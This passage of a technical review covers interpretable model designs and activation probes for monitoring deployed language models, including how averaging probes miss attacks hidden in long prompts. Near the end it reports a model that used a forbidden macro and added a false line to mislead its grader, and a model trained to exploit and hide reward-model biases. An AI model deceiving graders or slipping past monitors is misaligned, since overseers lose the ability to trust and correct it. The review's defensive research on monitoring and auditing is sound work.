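OpenAI's researchers think their models could be improved, for example by better training that might put to use the many neurons that never become active. But they argue that even purpose-built chips would need extra space to wire irregular connections, so dense models will keep an advantage. They conclude that weight-sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". Most of their experimental models have eight layers and read at most 256 tokens of Python code at a time. Training on more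 data improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger.

### What Guide Labs means by a fixed cost

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, called interpretability a "fixed tax". They trained pairs of models at three sizes, with a concept layer in only one model of each pair. Some pairs predicted the next token and others filled in hidden tokens. The learning curves within each pair almost overlapped on five benchmarks.

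Madsen and colleagues later measured the cost more carefully. They trained models of several sizes at each of four compute budgets and estimated the lowest loss L that each design could reach with compute C. The results roughly followed a power law:

L = a · C^(−α)

In this formula, the extra compute a concept layer requires is a fixed multiple if the layer only raises a, but the multiple grows with scale if the layer lowers α. Suppose α is 0.06 and the layer raises a by 2 percent. Making up the difference takes 1.02^(1/0.06), or about 1.4, times as much compute, whatever the size of the model. If the layer instead lowered α to 0.05, the multiple would quadruple with every thousandfold increase in the ordinary model's compute.

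Madsen and colleagues found no such decrease in α. For models that predict the next token, α was 0.060 without the concept layer and 0.070 with it. For models that fill in hidden tokens, it was 0.053 and 0.072. The concept models were therefore catching up as size increased, which the team attributes to the unusual inefficiency of the smallest ones. The list of concepts is equally long for every model, so in a network of 10 million parameters the concept layer makes up about 89 percent of the total. The improvement with size will probably be less steep for larger models.

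The comparison also covers a narrower range of compute than the headline figure of three orders of magnitude suggests. The ordinary models used about 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations and the concept models about 10¹⁹ to 3 × 10²⁰, so the ranges overlap by only a factor of ten. The rest of the span comes from Steerling-8B, which used 7.6 × 10²². The team predicted from the small concept models that Steerling would reach a loss of 2.61, and it reached 2.72. This is good evidence that concept models improve predictably, but it doesn't show how an ordinary model would have done with the same data and compute.

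The team's compute formula does not include labelling 11 billion passages with concepts, though later models could reuse the labels. Steerling keeps a leftover term, which the 2025 design did not have, so its low figures depend partly on leaving some of the prediction unexplained.

### What Steerling's benchmark scores show

Steerling came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This is respectable, but the comparison does not isolate the concept layer's effect on the score, because Steerling also differs from those models in its data and training method.

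Its weakest results probably have little to do with concepts. After the main stage of training, it answered 30 percent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25 percent. It solved 14 percent of the school maths problems in GSM8K and 5 percent of the short programming exercises in HumanEval. Madsen and colleagues attribute these results to a schedule that hid too many tokens late in training and to a shortage of maths and code in the data.

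A trial run on 10 billion tokens of a better mixture raised the scores to 42, 33 and 5.5 percent. The team then trained the model on 150 billion tokens of that mixture, so the finished version presumably does better. For comparison, Gemma-2-9B, an open model Google released in 2024, scored 70 percent on MMLU in a test by Chen, Engels and Tegmark (*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

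### Constraining the input to every MLP

A third design constrains more of the network than Guide Labs's does and less than OpenAI's. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, put a sparse bottleneck in front of every MLP. The bottleneck rewrites the stream as a sum of a few features, much as a sparse autoencoder does. The MLP receives only that sum, so features the bottleneck drops can't affect it.

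Mack and colleagues calculate each feature's direction from the feature's number, because learning and storing a huge list of directions for every layer would be slow. A fixed rule makes every coordinate of a direction 1/√d or −1/√d, where d is the width of the stream, except for a few features whose directions are the stream's own coordinate axes. The rule guarantees that the dot product of any two directions is at most 2/√d + 1/d in absolute value. For a stream 2,048 numbers wide, this is about 0.04, so the directions are nearly perpendicular.

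The largest of these models, with 1.3 billion parameters, needed 6.7 times as many tokens as an ordinary model to reach a similar loss, and each token took 1.22 times as long. Multiplying the two gives about 8 times the training time. The same calculation gives about 14 times for a model with 200 million parameters. The ratio may fall as models grow, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

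In return, researchers could change the model's answers on all three tasks by editing fewer features than they needed with sparse autoencoders on an ordinary model. Written descriptions of the features were somewhat less accurate, scoring 0.80, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for the autoencoders. The researchers left the attention steps unconstrained because a bottleneck there made the features harder to interpret.

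| Design | What it constrains | Compute compared with an ordinary model of equal ability | Largest readable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept layer | The input to the unembedding | Slightly more, by Guide Labs' estimate | 8 billion parameters |
| Parity bottleneck | The input to every MLP | About 8 to 14 times | 1.3 billion parameters |
| Sparse weights | Nearly every weight | 100 to 1,000 times | Tens of millions of non-zero weights |

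Across the three designs, the penalty for readability rises with the share of the computation that people can follow. Three designs from three teams are too few to establish a general rule, and better engineering could reduce the two larger penalties. For now, the design with the smallest penalty leaves most of the network as hard to read as before.

All three are far from the best models in use in late 2026. Developers don't publish the sizes of the leading closed models, but the open Qwen3.5 model to which Nanda's team fitted a Jacobian lens has about 50 times as many parameters as Steerling. People use the leading models as agents that write and run whole programs, while Steerling failed most of HumanEval's short exercises in the trial run. OpenAI's researchers hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, which came out in 2020.

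### Bridges from a sparse model to a dense one

Since a readable frontier model is out of reach for now, several teams have tried to convert or translate existing models. OpenAI leaves the dense model unchanged and trains a weight-sparse model to pair with it, with a bridge between the two before every attention step and every MLP. Each bridge's encoder multiplies the dense model's activation by a matrix and keeps only the largest entries to produce an activation for the sparse model. Its decoder linearly maps the sparse model's activation back to one for the dense model.

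Besides learning to predict text, the sparse model and the bridges learn to meet three conditions:

- The encoder and decoder should translate each model's activations accurately into the other's.
- If a run starts in the dense model and crosses to the sparse one, the final probabilities should match those of the dense model.
- The same should hold for a run that starts in the sparse model and crosses to the dense one.

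Ideally, every mixture of dense and sparse steps would work. A four-layer model has eight steps, which allows 2⁸ = 256 mixtures, so the researchers trained only on runs that switch between dense and sparse steps once.

They then used the bridges to steer a dense model with four layers. They picked one channel of the sparse model's circuit by hand and recorded its activation a on the actual prompt and a′ on a contrasting one. If d is the direction that the bridge assigns to this channel in the dense model, the edit to the dense stream is:

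Δh = s · (a′ − a) · d

The strength s runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which applies the full difference.

One experiment used a channel that represents the type of quotation mark. The prompt contained a string that opened with a double quote, and the edit moved the channel towards its value for a single quote. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. The other experiment used a channel that is strongly negative on lines of code that begin with "if", "while" or "except", all of which end in a colon. The prompt ended in "return True", which should be followed by a new line. Moving the channel towards its value for "while True" made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker.

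The edits had the predicted effects, so the directions identified with the bridges affect the dense model's behavior. But both edits came late in the network, before the last attention step and the last MLP, where little computation remained. The edits therefore don't show that the dense model reaches its answer by the same steps as the sparse circuit.

Bridges pass the frozen-model test because removing them leaves the dense model unchanged. Their weakness is that someone still has to train the sparse partner, which OpenAI's researchers consider infeasible for a full explanation of a frontier model. They suggest training a partner only on a narrow, important kind of text, such as cases of deception or refusal.

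### Fine-tuning a model to attend to fewer tokens

Ordinary attention gives every earlier token some weight, so information can arrive from anywhere in the text. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned existing models to use far fewer of these connections. They gave each connection a gate that is either open (1) or closed (0):

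output at position i = Σⱼ gateᵢⱼ · weightᵢⱼ · valueⱼ

Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss at or below a target. Whenever the loss falls below the target, the pressure to close gates increases.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Fine-tuning | All weights | LoRA |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss, reached to within 0.01 | 3.50 | 2.29 |
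| Connections still in use | 0.22% | 0.44% |

For OLMo, the increase in loss means the model assigns about 4 percent less probability to the correct next token on average. It largely kept its scores on a range of benchmarks. The circuits that accounted for 90 percent of the models' preference for the right answer had up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections. With fewer of both, an analyst can also more easily tell which head carried information from one feature to another in an attribution graph.

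The results suggest that much of ordinary attention is redundant, at least for short texts. Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2 on sequences of 64 tokens and OLMo on sequences of 512, whereas an agent may have to find one detail among many thousands of tokens. The MLPs also stay dense. Barez and colleagues list the need for fine-tuning as the method's main limitation, and this need is also why the method fails the frozen-model test. The simpler circuits are in the fine-tuned model, and the original may still spread the same computation over many heads.

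### Adding a concept layer to a finished model

Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, inserted a layer of named concepts into a small sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector for tasks such as classification. They chose 100 concepts from Wikipedia's categories and ran each one through the first part of the model to get its vector. With these vectors as the rows of a matrix M, the new layer replaces the activation h with:

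h′ = M⁺M h

Mh is a list of 100 numbers that measure how strongly h matches each concept, and the pseudoinverse M⁺ turns them back into an activation. The encoder's activations have 384 dimensions, so much of the original information is lost. The researchers then retrained the later layers to imitate the original model, which took several hours on one processor.

Conversion hardly changed accuracy on three classification tasks, but it did change individual answers. One version with two concept layers classified restaurant and business reviews as positive or negative with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 90.8 percent for the original. The two models disagreed on 6.8 percent of the reviews. With only two possible answers, the converted model must have got about 3.5 percent newly wrong and 3.3 percent newly right. Some of the disagreement may come from the separate classifiers the researchers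 trained for the two models. When they kept the original classifier, agreement on the reviews was 91 to 94 percent, depending on the version, and accuracy fell by 1 to 3 percentage points.

The names also constrain the model less than they seem to. M⁺M projects h onto the space that the 100 concept vectors span, so any other 100 concepts that span the same space would produce the same model. The layer limits what information reaches the later layers, but nothing makes those layers use the "politics" concept to represent politics. This method also fails the frozen-model test, and the experiment doesn't show how well it would work on a model that generates text.

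### Adapting a model to its sparse autoencoder

Feeding a sparse autoencoder's reconstructed activations back into the stream forces all later layers to work from its features, but the reconstruction errors make the model worse. Chen and colleagues kept the autoencoder fixed and used LoRA to fine-tune the model with the autoencoder in place, training it to match the original model's probabilities.

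This closed 30 to 55 percent of the gap in loss for Gemma-2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, with only 15 million tokens of training. The scores on MMLU recovered less:

| Model | Original | With the autoencoder inserted | With the autoencoder and LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.3% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 64.2% | 65.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72.1% | 70.9% | 71.3% |

LoRA recovered only a quarter to a third of the lost points, and the gain for the largest model is within the margin of error. Although the loss improved on average, it got worse on 37 percent of tokens. The method makes the model work better with its features, but the features are no easier to understand, since descriptions of them were no more accurate than before (0.83 in both cases).

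All this concerns one autoencoder at one layer. With seven inserted into Llama-3.1-8B, the loss was 7.83 before LoRA and 2.78 after it. This reduction could help researchers trace connections between features in different layers, but it again comes from changing the model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability research usually leaves the model frozen and that changing it may be unacceptable for some purposes.

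### When a converted model would be good enough

A converted model that fails the frozen-model test can still replace the original. If a developer deployed the sparse-attention version of OLMo, the simpler circuits would describe the model people were using. The developer would have to repeat its safety tests but would not have to pretrain a new model.

Conversion is less suitable for investigating a fault that already exists. These methods are designed to preserve average behaviour, and a fault that appears in one conversation in 100,000 hardly affects that average. Fine-tuning could remove the fault, or change its cause, without anyone noticing, so an auditor would still need the original model.

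### Results that would shift the balance

A near-frontier model that was readable in its inner layers as well as at its output would do the most to weaken the case for interpreting ordinary models, and it might be able to use somewhat more compute than they do. A developer could accept twice as much for reliable explanations, but 8 times would be hard to justify for the largest models, and 100 times impossible. Mack and colleagues' design is the one to watch. If the compute it needs relative to an ordinary model keeps falling at 10 or 100 billion parameters, the argument that readable models need too much compute will be much weaker.

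To measure how much the concept layer reduces performance, Guide Labs could train an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model on Steerling's data with the same compute. A small difference between the two models would confirm that the reduction is small at this size, but the comparison wouldn't show the effect of making the layers below the concept layer readable.

The decisive test of bridges would pair a large dense model with a sparse model trained on one behaviour, such as refusing requests. If researchers could use the sparse model's circuit to predict which unusual requests the dense model would wrongly accept, they could get the benefits of a readable model without replacing the one in use.

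## What a method must do to work on a deployed model

Readable models are still too weak or too expensive to replace the leading ones, so a method for reading the residual stream has to work on ordinary models that are busy with a job. Most experiments so far used models that nobody was waiting for and inputs that the researchers had chosen. A deployed model answers many people at once, receives whatever they send, and changes when its developer updates it. A tool for such a model has to meet six conditions:

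| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| A tool that only reads leaves the outputs unchanged | Run the same requests with and without it, and compare the scores of possible next tokens |
| Whoever runs the tool can get the activations | Record the stream at the required layer during a live request |
| The tool works inside the serving system | Send many requests at once to the exact version that users get, and compare each reading with one taken on its own |
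| It handles the inputs the job brings | Fix the alarm threshold, then count errors on real traffic, including the longest inputs |
| It beats simpler methods | Give the same cases to a plain probe, a text search and a language model that reads the transcript |
| It still works after an update | Repeat these tests on every new version, and refit the tool if it fails |

A monitor that checks every request has to meet all six requirements. An audit before release doesn't need to run inside the serving system and can use much more compute on each activation.

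### Getting at the activations

Two runs of the same request on a live system can differ slightly even with no tool attached, which makes outputs harder to compare than in a laboratory. In the experiment that rewarded even numbers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that tiny numerical differences between runs could change whether Opus 4.6 gave an odd or an even answer. A fair test therefore repeats each request several times without the tool, then checks that attaching it adds no further variation.

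Customers of a closed model receive text and, from some providers, the probabilities of the most likely tokens, but not the residual stream. *What do your logits know?* (2026) studies the final scores partly because they are easier to obtain than the stream. Customers have to rely on the developer to run any tool that reads the stream and to report the results honestly. With an open model, anyone with the hardware can run these tools.

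Some software also works only on smaller models. According to *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026), existing logit lens programs typically need several passes through the model or run on a single processor, so they suit only models below about 10 billion parameters. Better engineering can remove this limit. Nanda's team fitted a Jacobian lens to a model 40 times that size.

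### Running inside the serving system

A server usually processes requests from many users in batches, so one array holds activations from different conversations. A monitor that mixes them up may flag the wrong user. *Undercurrent* (2026), a system for running probes on live traffic, requires that a probe's state for one request never leak into another. A probe that keeps a running score must also receive activations in token order.

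*Undercurrent* offers two ways to attach a probe. An inline probe runs as part of text generation and can stop a reply before the next token, but it delays every token by the time the probe takes to run. An asynchronous probe runs separately on copies of the activations, which it receives through a queue. If it falls behind, it loses data instead of slowing the model down. Losing data is acceptable for estimating how often something happens, but less so for stopping an attack, because the missing activations might be the ones needed to detect it.

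Providers also often compress a model by storing its weights at lower precision, which changes the activations slightly. A probe trained on the uncompressed model may still work, but only a test on the compressed version can show this. *Undercurrent* requires that wrong settings or incompatible software cause an error, because a probe that receives the wrong activations will otherwise keep producing scores that look normal.

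### What one reading costs

A model with 8 billion parameters performs about 8 billion multiplications per token, roughly one for each weight. If its stream is 4,096 numbers wide, the cost of reading one activation ranges from almost nothing to far more than running the model:

| Tool | Multiplications | Compared with the model's own work on one token |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4,096 | 0.00005% |
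| 1,000 linear probes | 4 million | 0.05% |
| Encoder of a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features | 65,536 × 4,096 = 268 million | 3% |
| Jacobian lens with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens | 4,096² + 150,000 × 4,096 = 631 million | 8% |
| Description of 100 words by a verbalizer of the same size | About 1 trillion | 130 times |

The last row is so large because 100 English words are about 130 tokens, and the verbalizer has to run once for each.

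Someone monitoring only a few features can skip most of a sparse autoencoder's computation. Each feature has its own row in the encoder, so computing one feature's strength takes 4,096 multiplications, the same as a linear probe. This shortcut doesn't work for TopK autoencoders, which must compare all the strengths to find the largest. *GateWatch* (2026), which builds probes from simple logical rules that people can read, also avoids computing the full list of features. It reports a stress test of 1,000 such probes running at once.

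Verbalizers require too much compute for live traffic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbalizers write about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every token of a 1,000-token reply would mean generating about 500,000 tokens. The researchers consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, a length an agent can easily exceed.

Auditors can describe a sample of tokens instead, but the sample may miss what they are looking for. The team searched for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test by describing 50 random tokens from each transcript. In one evaluation, which tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote about its suspicion more often than the verbalizer mentioned it. The written suspicion took up a small part of a response of several thousand tokens, so most samples missed it. Sampling doesn't fully explain the difference, because descriptions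 of the tokens right next to that passage didn't mention the suspicion either.

### Why most alarms are false

Probes are cheap enough to check every token, but a monitor for rare events also needs an extremely low rate of false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10 million requests are harmful, and a probe detects 90 percent of harmful requests while raising a false alarm on 0.1 percent of harmless ones:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
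|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Alarms | 90 | About 10,000 |

Only 90 of about 10,090 alarms, or 0.9 percent, are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million.

Some events that developers look for are about this rare. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. Even at 0.01 percent, only 8 percent of this probe's alarms would be real.

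A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent is also optimistic for many tasks. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) tested probes that detect mistakes in a model's calls to external tools. With the threshold set to catch 90 percent of mistakes, the probes raised false alarms on about 34 percent of correct calls in models with 70 billion parameters, and on 50 to 60 percent in models with about 8 billion. Such mistakes are much more common than attacks, but investigating every alarm would still waste a lot of time.

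False alarms are a bigger problem with agents because the monitor can be wrong at every step of a task. If a probe has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, it will interrupt about 39 percent of harmless 50-step tasks (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) therefore sets thresholds based on the error rate over whole conversations.

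Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. A probe can have a high AUROC and still be useless as a monitor. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe for AI agents that had an AUROC of 0.922. At a threshold chosen to allow 5 percent false alarms, it caught none of 38 positive cases. This can happen if the positive cases score higher than about 92 percent of the negative ones but none reaches the top 5 percent. Thresholds chosen to allow 10 percent false alarms produced 19 to 20 percent on new data. Gao had planned to use at least 40 positive cases and calls the evidence insufficient, but the example shows why a monitor needs testing at the threshold it will use.

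### How Gemini's probes failed on long prompts

The most detailed public account of probes for a deployed model is Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). It describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks by reading the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash at a layer halfway through the model. Google has since used the findings to add probes to public versions of Gemini.

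The team trained the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short prompts, because the activations of long prompts take up so much memory. But Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, so they also tested the probes on attacks hidden in prompts that were mostly ordinary computer code. Many of these prompts were close to the limit. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all the tokens missed 99 percent of the attacks.

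A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a short attack in a long prompt. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt. The probe gives each of those tokens a score of 5 and every other token a score of −1, and it raises an alarm if the average is above 0. The average is almost exactly −1, so the probe raises no alarm.

An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others. If vⱼ is the score of token j and sⱼ is a learned measure of its importance, the combined score is:

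A = Σⱼ e^(sⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

If sⱼ is 5 for each token of the attack and 0 for every other token, each attack token has 148 times the weight of an ordinary one. But there are so many ordinary tokens that they still have 98 percent of the total weight. The combined score is −0.9, and the attack gets through again.

The team's MultiMax probe takes the highest token score instead of an average. This finds the attack however long the prompt is, but a single odd token can now cause a false alarm, and a long prompt contains many tokens that might. The design the team selected takes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens, then uses the highest of these averages. An attack usually extends over several tokens, while an odd score often affects only one:

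| Way of combining scores | Attack of 100 tokens | No attack, but one odd token with a score of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Attention-weighted average | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Highest token | 5 | 6 (false alarm) |
| Highest average of ten tokens | 5 | −0.3 |

The last column assumes that the odd token gets no extra attention. Real probes combine several such scores, called heads, but the results follow the same pattern:

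| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error on all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Selected probe (highest average of ten tokens) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
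| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to classify the prompt | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.2% |

In the weighted error, a false alarm on ordinary traffic has ten times the weight of a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless security question has less than half the weight of a missed attack. Training on long prompts also solved the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

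AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve it, generated about 2,500 designs from an attention probe. The best of these also used the highest scores instead of averages, and they performed about as well as the team's own designs.

The linear probe's overall result probably understates what linear probes can do. Kramár and colleagues tuned their training settings for larger probes, and on other datasets their linear probe did much worse than an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work. But better training would not fix the averaging. None of the classifiers, including the language models, was reliable against people who disguised their requests.

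### Adding a language model for the uncertain cases

An alternative to a probe is to have another language model read and judge each request. This doesn't require access to activations, but using a comparably capable model could double the compute per request. A probe uses less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a language-model classifier, because the deployed model has already computed the activations.

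Kramár and colleagues write that one variant of their selected probe outperformed all the language models, but its weighted error in their results table is 2.5 percent, compared with 2.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results better support their more modest claim that the best probes are comparable to Flash and Pro at a tiny fraction of the cost.

Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash worked best. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and passes the other requests to Flash. With the best pair of thresholds, the combination called Flash for about 8 percent of inputs (an appendix gives about 3 percent) and had a lower error than either classifier alone. Calling Flash more often made the results worse, so the probe must be right on some requests where the two disagree. The error bars are wide, so the saving is more certain than the improvement in accuracy.

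A second classifier helps detect rare events because it can discard most of the first one's false alarms. The selected probe alone flagged 0.7 percent of short, harmless coding prompts, which would mean 70,000 false alarms in 10 million such requests. If a language model then checked those 70,000 and wrongly confirmed 1 percent, 700 would remain. The two classifiers probably make some of the same mistakes, especially on legitimate questions about security, so the real reduction would be smaller.

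These probes check only what users send. Kramár and colleagues did not test whether a probe can stop a harmful reply partway through, which would be more useful for monitoring agents.

### Whether sparse autoencoders make better probes

A probe built on a sparse autoencoder's features might need fewer examples than an ordinary probe and work better on new kinds of input. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes.

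A researcher who tries enough autoencoders can always find one that does well on a given test. To avoid this, the team imagined two practitioners. One could choose from five ordinary methods, and the other could also choose probes built on sparse autoencoders. Each picked the method that did best on validation data, and the team scored that choice on new data. The second practitioner chose an autoencoder on 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average. Autoencoders also brought no meaningful improvement with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

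They also often did worse than logistic regression when the inputs changed. In one task, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but on French translations of the texts its AUROC fell to 0.64 (chance is 0.5). The feature represented the English phrase instead of the idea, which a description such as "mentions of living rooms" would not have revealed.

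An earlier Anthropic study reported a small advantage for sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak comparison may explain it. In their tests, autoencoder probes did better than ordinary probes on 19.6 percent of tasks when the autoencoder probes could use every token and the ordinary probes only the last one. That fell to 8.7 percent when both could use every token, and to 2.2 percent when both used only the last.

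Sparse autoencoders helped the team notice problems in the data. In a task to tell AI-written text from human text, the team found a strong feature for punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers later found that the ordinary probe also responded to punctuation, so it could have helped them find the same problem. In a grammar task, many labels seemed wrong. On the mislabeled examples, one autoencoder feature gave the right answer more often than an ordinary probe did.

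The study covers autoencoders released up to the end of 2024. Newer designs did slightly better than older ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. *GateWatch* also concluded, in November 2026, that probes built on sparse autoencoders take more compute without consistently doing better. An ordinary probe is therefore the sensible default for a monitor with a known target, unless people also need to read the reasons for an alarm.

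### What a verbalizer adds to an audit

Auditors often don't know what they are looking for, and they can choose which activations to describe, so the large amount of compute a verbalizer needs matters less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how much a verbalizer helped in their test with the hidden motive in Claude Haiku 3.5. The model's pretraining text included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's replies during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

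An AI auditor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the model, used the tools it had, and wrote a report. The auditor succeeded if the report established that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. The verbalizer helped auditors who had no access to the training data, though they still succeeded only 12 to 15 percent of the time. It also helped auditors who could search all the training data, but made no difference to those who could search only the pretraining text.

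Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any of these conditions. Auditors with all the data did worse than those with only the pretraining text. They expected the fault to come from later training and mostly searched there, but the documents were in the pretraining text. Telling them to search all the data might have helped as much as a verbalizer did.

Two features of the setup favoured the verbalizer. It began as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights contained some knowledge of the invented study, and some of what it reported about the study may have come from those weights instead of the activations. That would not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the fault. The researchers also changed an earlier study's grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the rules had undervalued. The verbalizer mainly helped auditors connect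 a habit to its cause, but did not help them find significantly more habits.

Barez and colleagues, however, cite a study in which activation oracles gave AI auditors no clear benefit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full text would probably do well on the tasks they used to track their verbalizers' progress, so good scores on them do not show that reading activations is necessary.

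An auditor could also ask the model whether it thinks a transcript comes from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the question might prompt the model to notice clues it had missed when it wrote the reply, and that a deceptive model might lie. These are good reasons not to rely on the answer alone, but asking takes almost no effort, so any comparison of methods should include it.

Anthropic already uses these methods in audits before release, and its system card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on the model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested and its unspoken reasoning about graders. In one training task described by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the instructions forbade macros, which are stored sequences of commands. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model meant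 this line to mislead a grader. A careful reader of the script could have seen that the line was false, so the verbalizer added only a hypothesis about the motive.

### Refitting tools after an update

A tool that stops working after an update usually gives no warning. Barez and colleagues point out that a steering vector can lose its effect without raising an error, and a monitor may miss activations it used to catch. They recommend tracking these tools on live data, combining them with checks on the model's outputs, and switching to cautious replies when a safeguard fails.

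Developers can test for this with a fixed set of labelled cases. After each update, they run the new model on these cases, record its activations, and check the tool's errors at the threshold in use. If the errors have increased, they can train a new probe on the same activations, but they then need other cases to test it. Refitting a probe on a few thousand examples is quick, while training a new verbalizer can take days.

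Old tools often still work after small model updates, as Anthropic's verbalizers did, but there is little systematic evidence about how long they last. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card, the verbalizer for Mythos Preview came from an earlier version of that model. A developer can't tell from this how a probe's false-alarm rate will change, and for rare events even a small increase can make the probe useless.

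### Models with several residual streams

Hyper-connections, a new design, replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, which the model mixes at every layer. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to models with several. They trained a four-stream model with 781 million parameters because no pretrained model with the version of hyper-connections they wanted to study was publicly available.

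If the rows of X are the streams and F is what a layer computes, the update is:

X′ = H_res X + H_postᵀ F(H_pre X)

H_pre combines the streams into one vector as the layer's input, H_post distributes the layer's output among the streams, and H_res mixes their existing contents. In this version, called manifold-constrained hyper-connections, each row and column of H_res sums to 1.

H_res can change a stream's value even when the layer writes nothing. Suppose two streams hold the numbers 4 and 0, and H_res keeps three quarters of each and moves a quarter into the other, which gives 3 and 1. The layer then outputs 2, and H_post adds all of it to the first stream and half of it to the second, which gives 5 and 2. Without the layer's output, a probe on the first stream would still have measured a drop from 4 to 3.

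The total still behaves like an ordinary residual stream. It was 4, mixing left it at 4, and the layer added 3. Mixing never changes the total, because the columns of H_res sum to 1. But a layer reads the combination that H_pre selects, which can differ from the total, so a tool that reads only the total may miss information the model uses.

Hyper-connections therefore break existing tools, but the methods behind those tools may still work. Researchers could train a linear probe on all four streams together, which takes four times as many weights, or train a sparse autoencoder on the combined vector that each layer reads. A lens has to account for how the model merges the streams before the unembedding. Peng and colleagues adapted ablation and a related intervention, but did not try lenses, sparse autoencoders or verbalizers.

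Their experiments suggest that testing whether a model uses a direction may require removing it from all the streams at once. They set two streams to zero, measured how much the output probabilities changed, then restored one of the two. This undid 58 to 84 percent of the change on average, depending on the pair, so the streams hold much of the same information. The model was weak (it answered only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts well enough for the team to use), so larger models may divide information differently. But if their streams also share information, removing a direction from one stream may hardly change the output even when the model depends on that direction.

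Barez and colleagues note that in mixture-of-experts models, which are already common, a change to the stream at one layer can alter which experts later layers select. If the output changes, researchers can't easily tell whether the model used the information they edited or whether the edit sent the token to different experts. Comparing the selected experts before and after the edit would at least show whether the routing changed.
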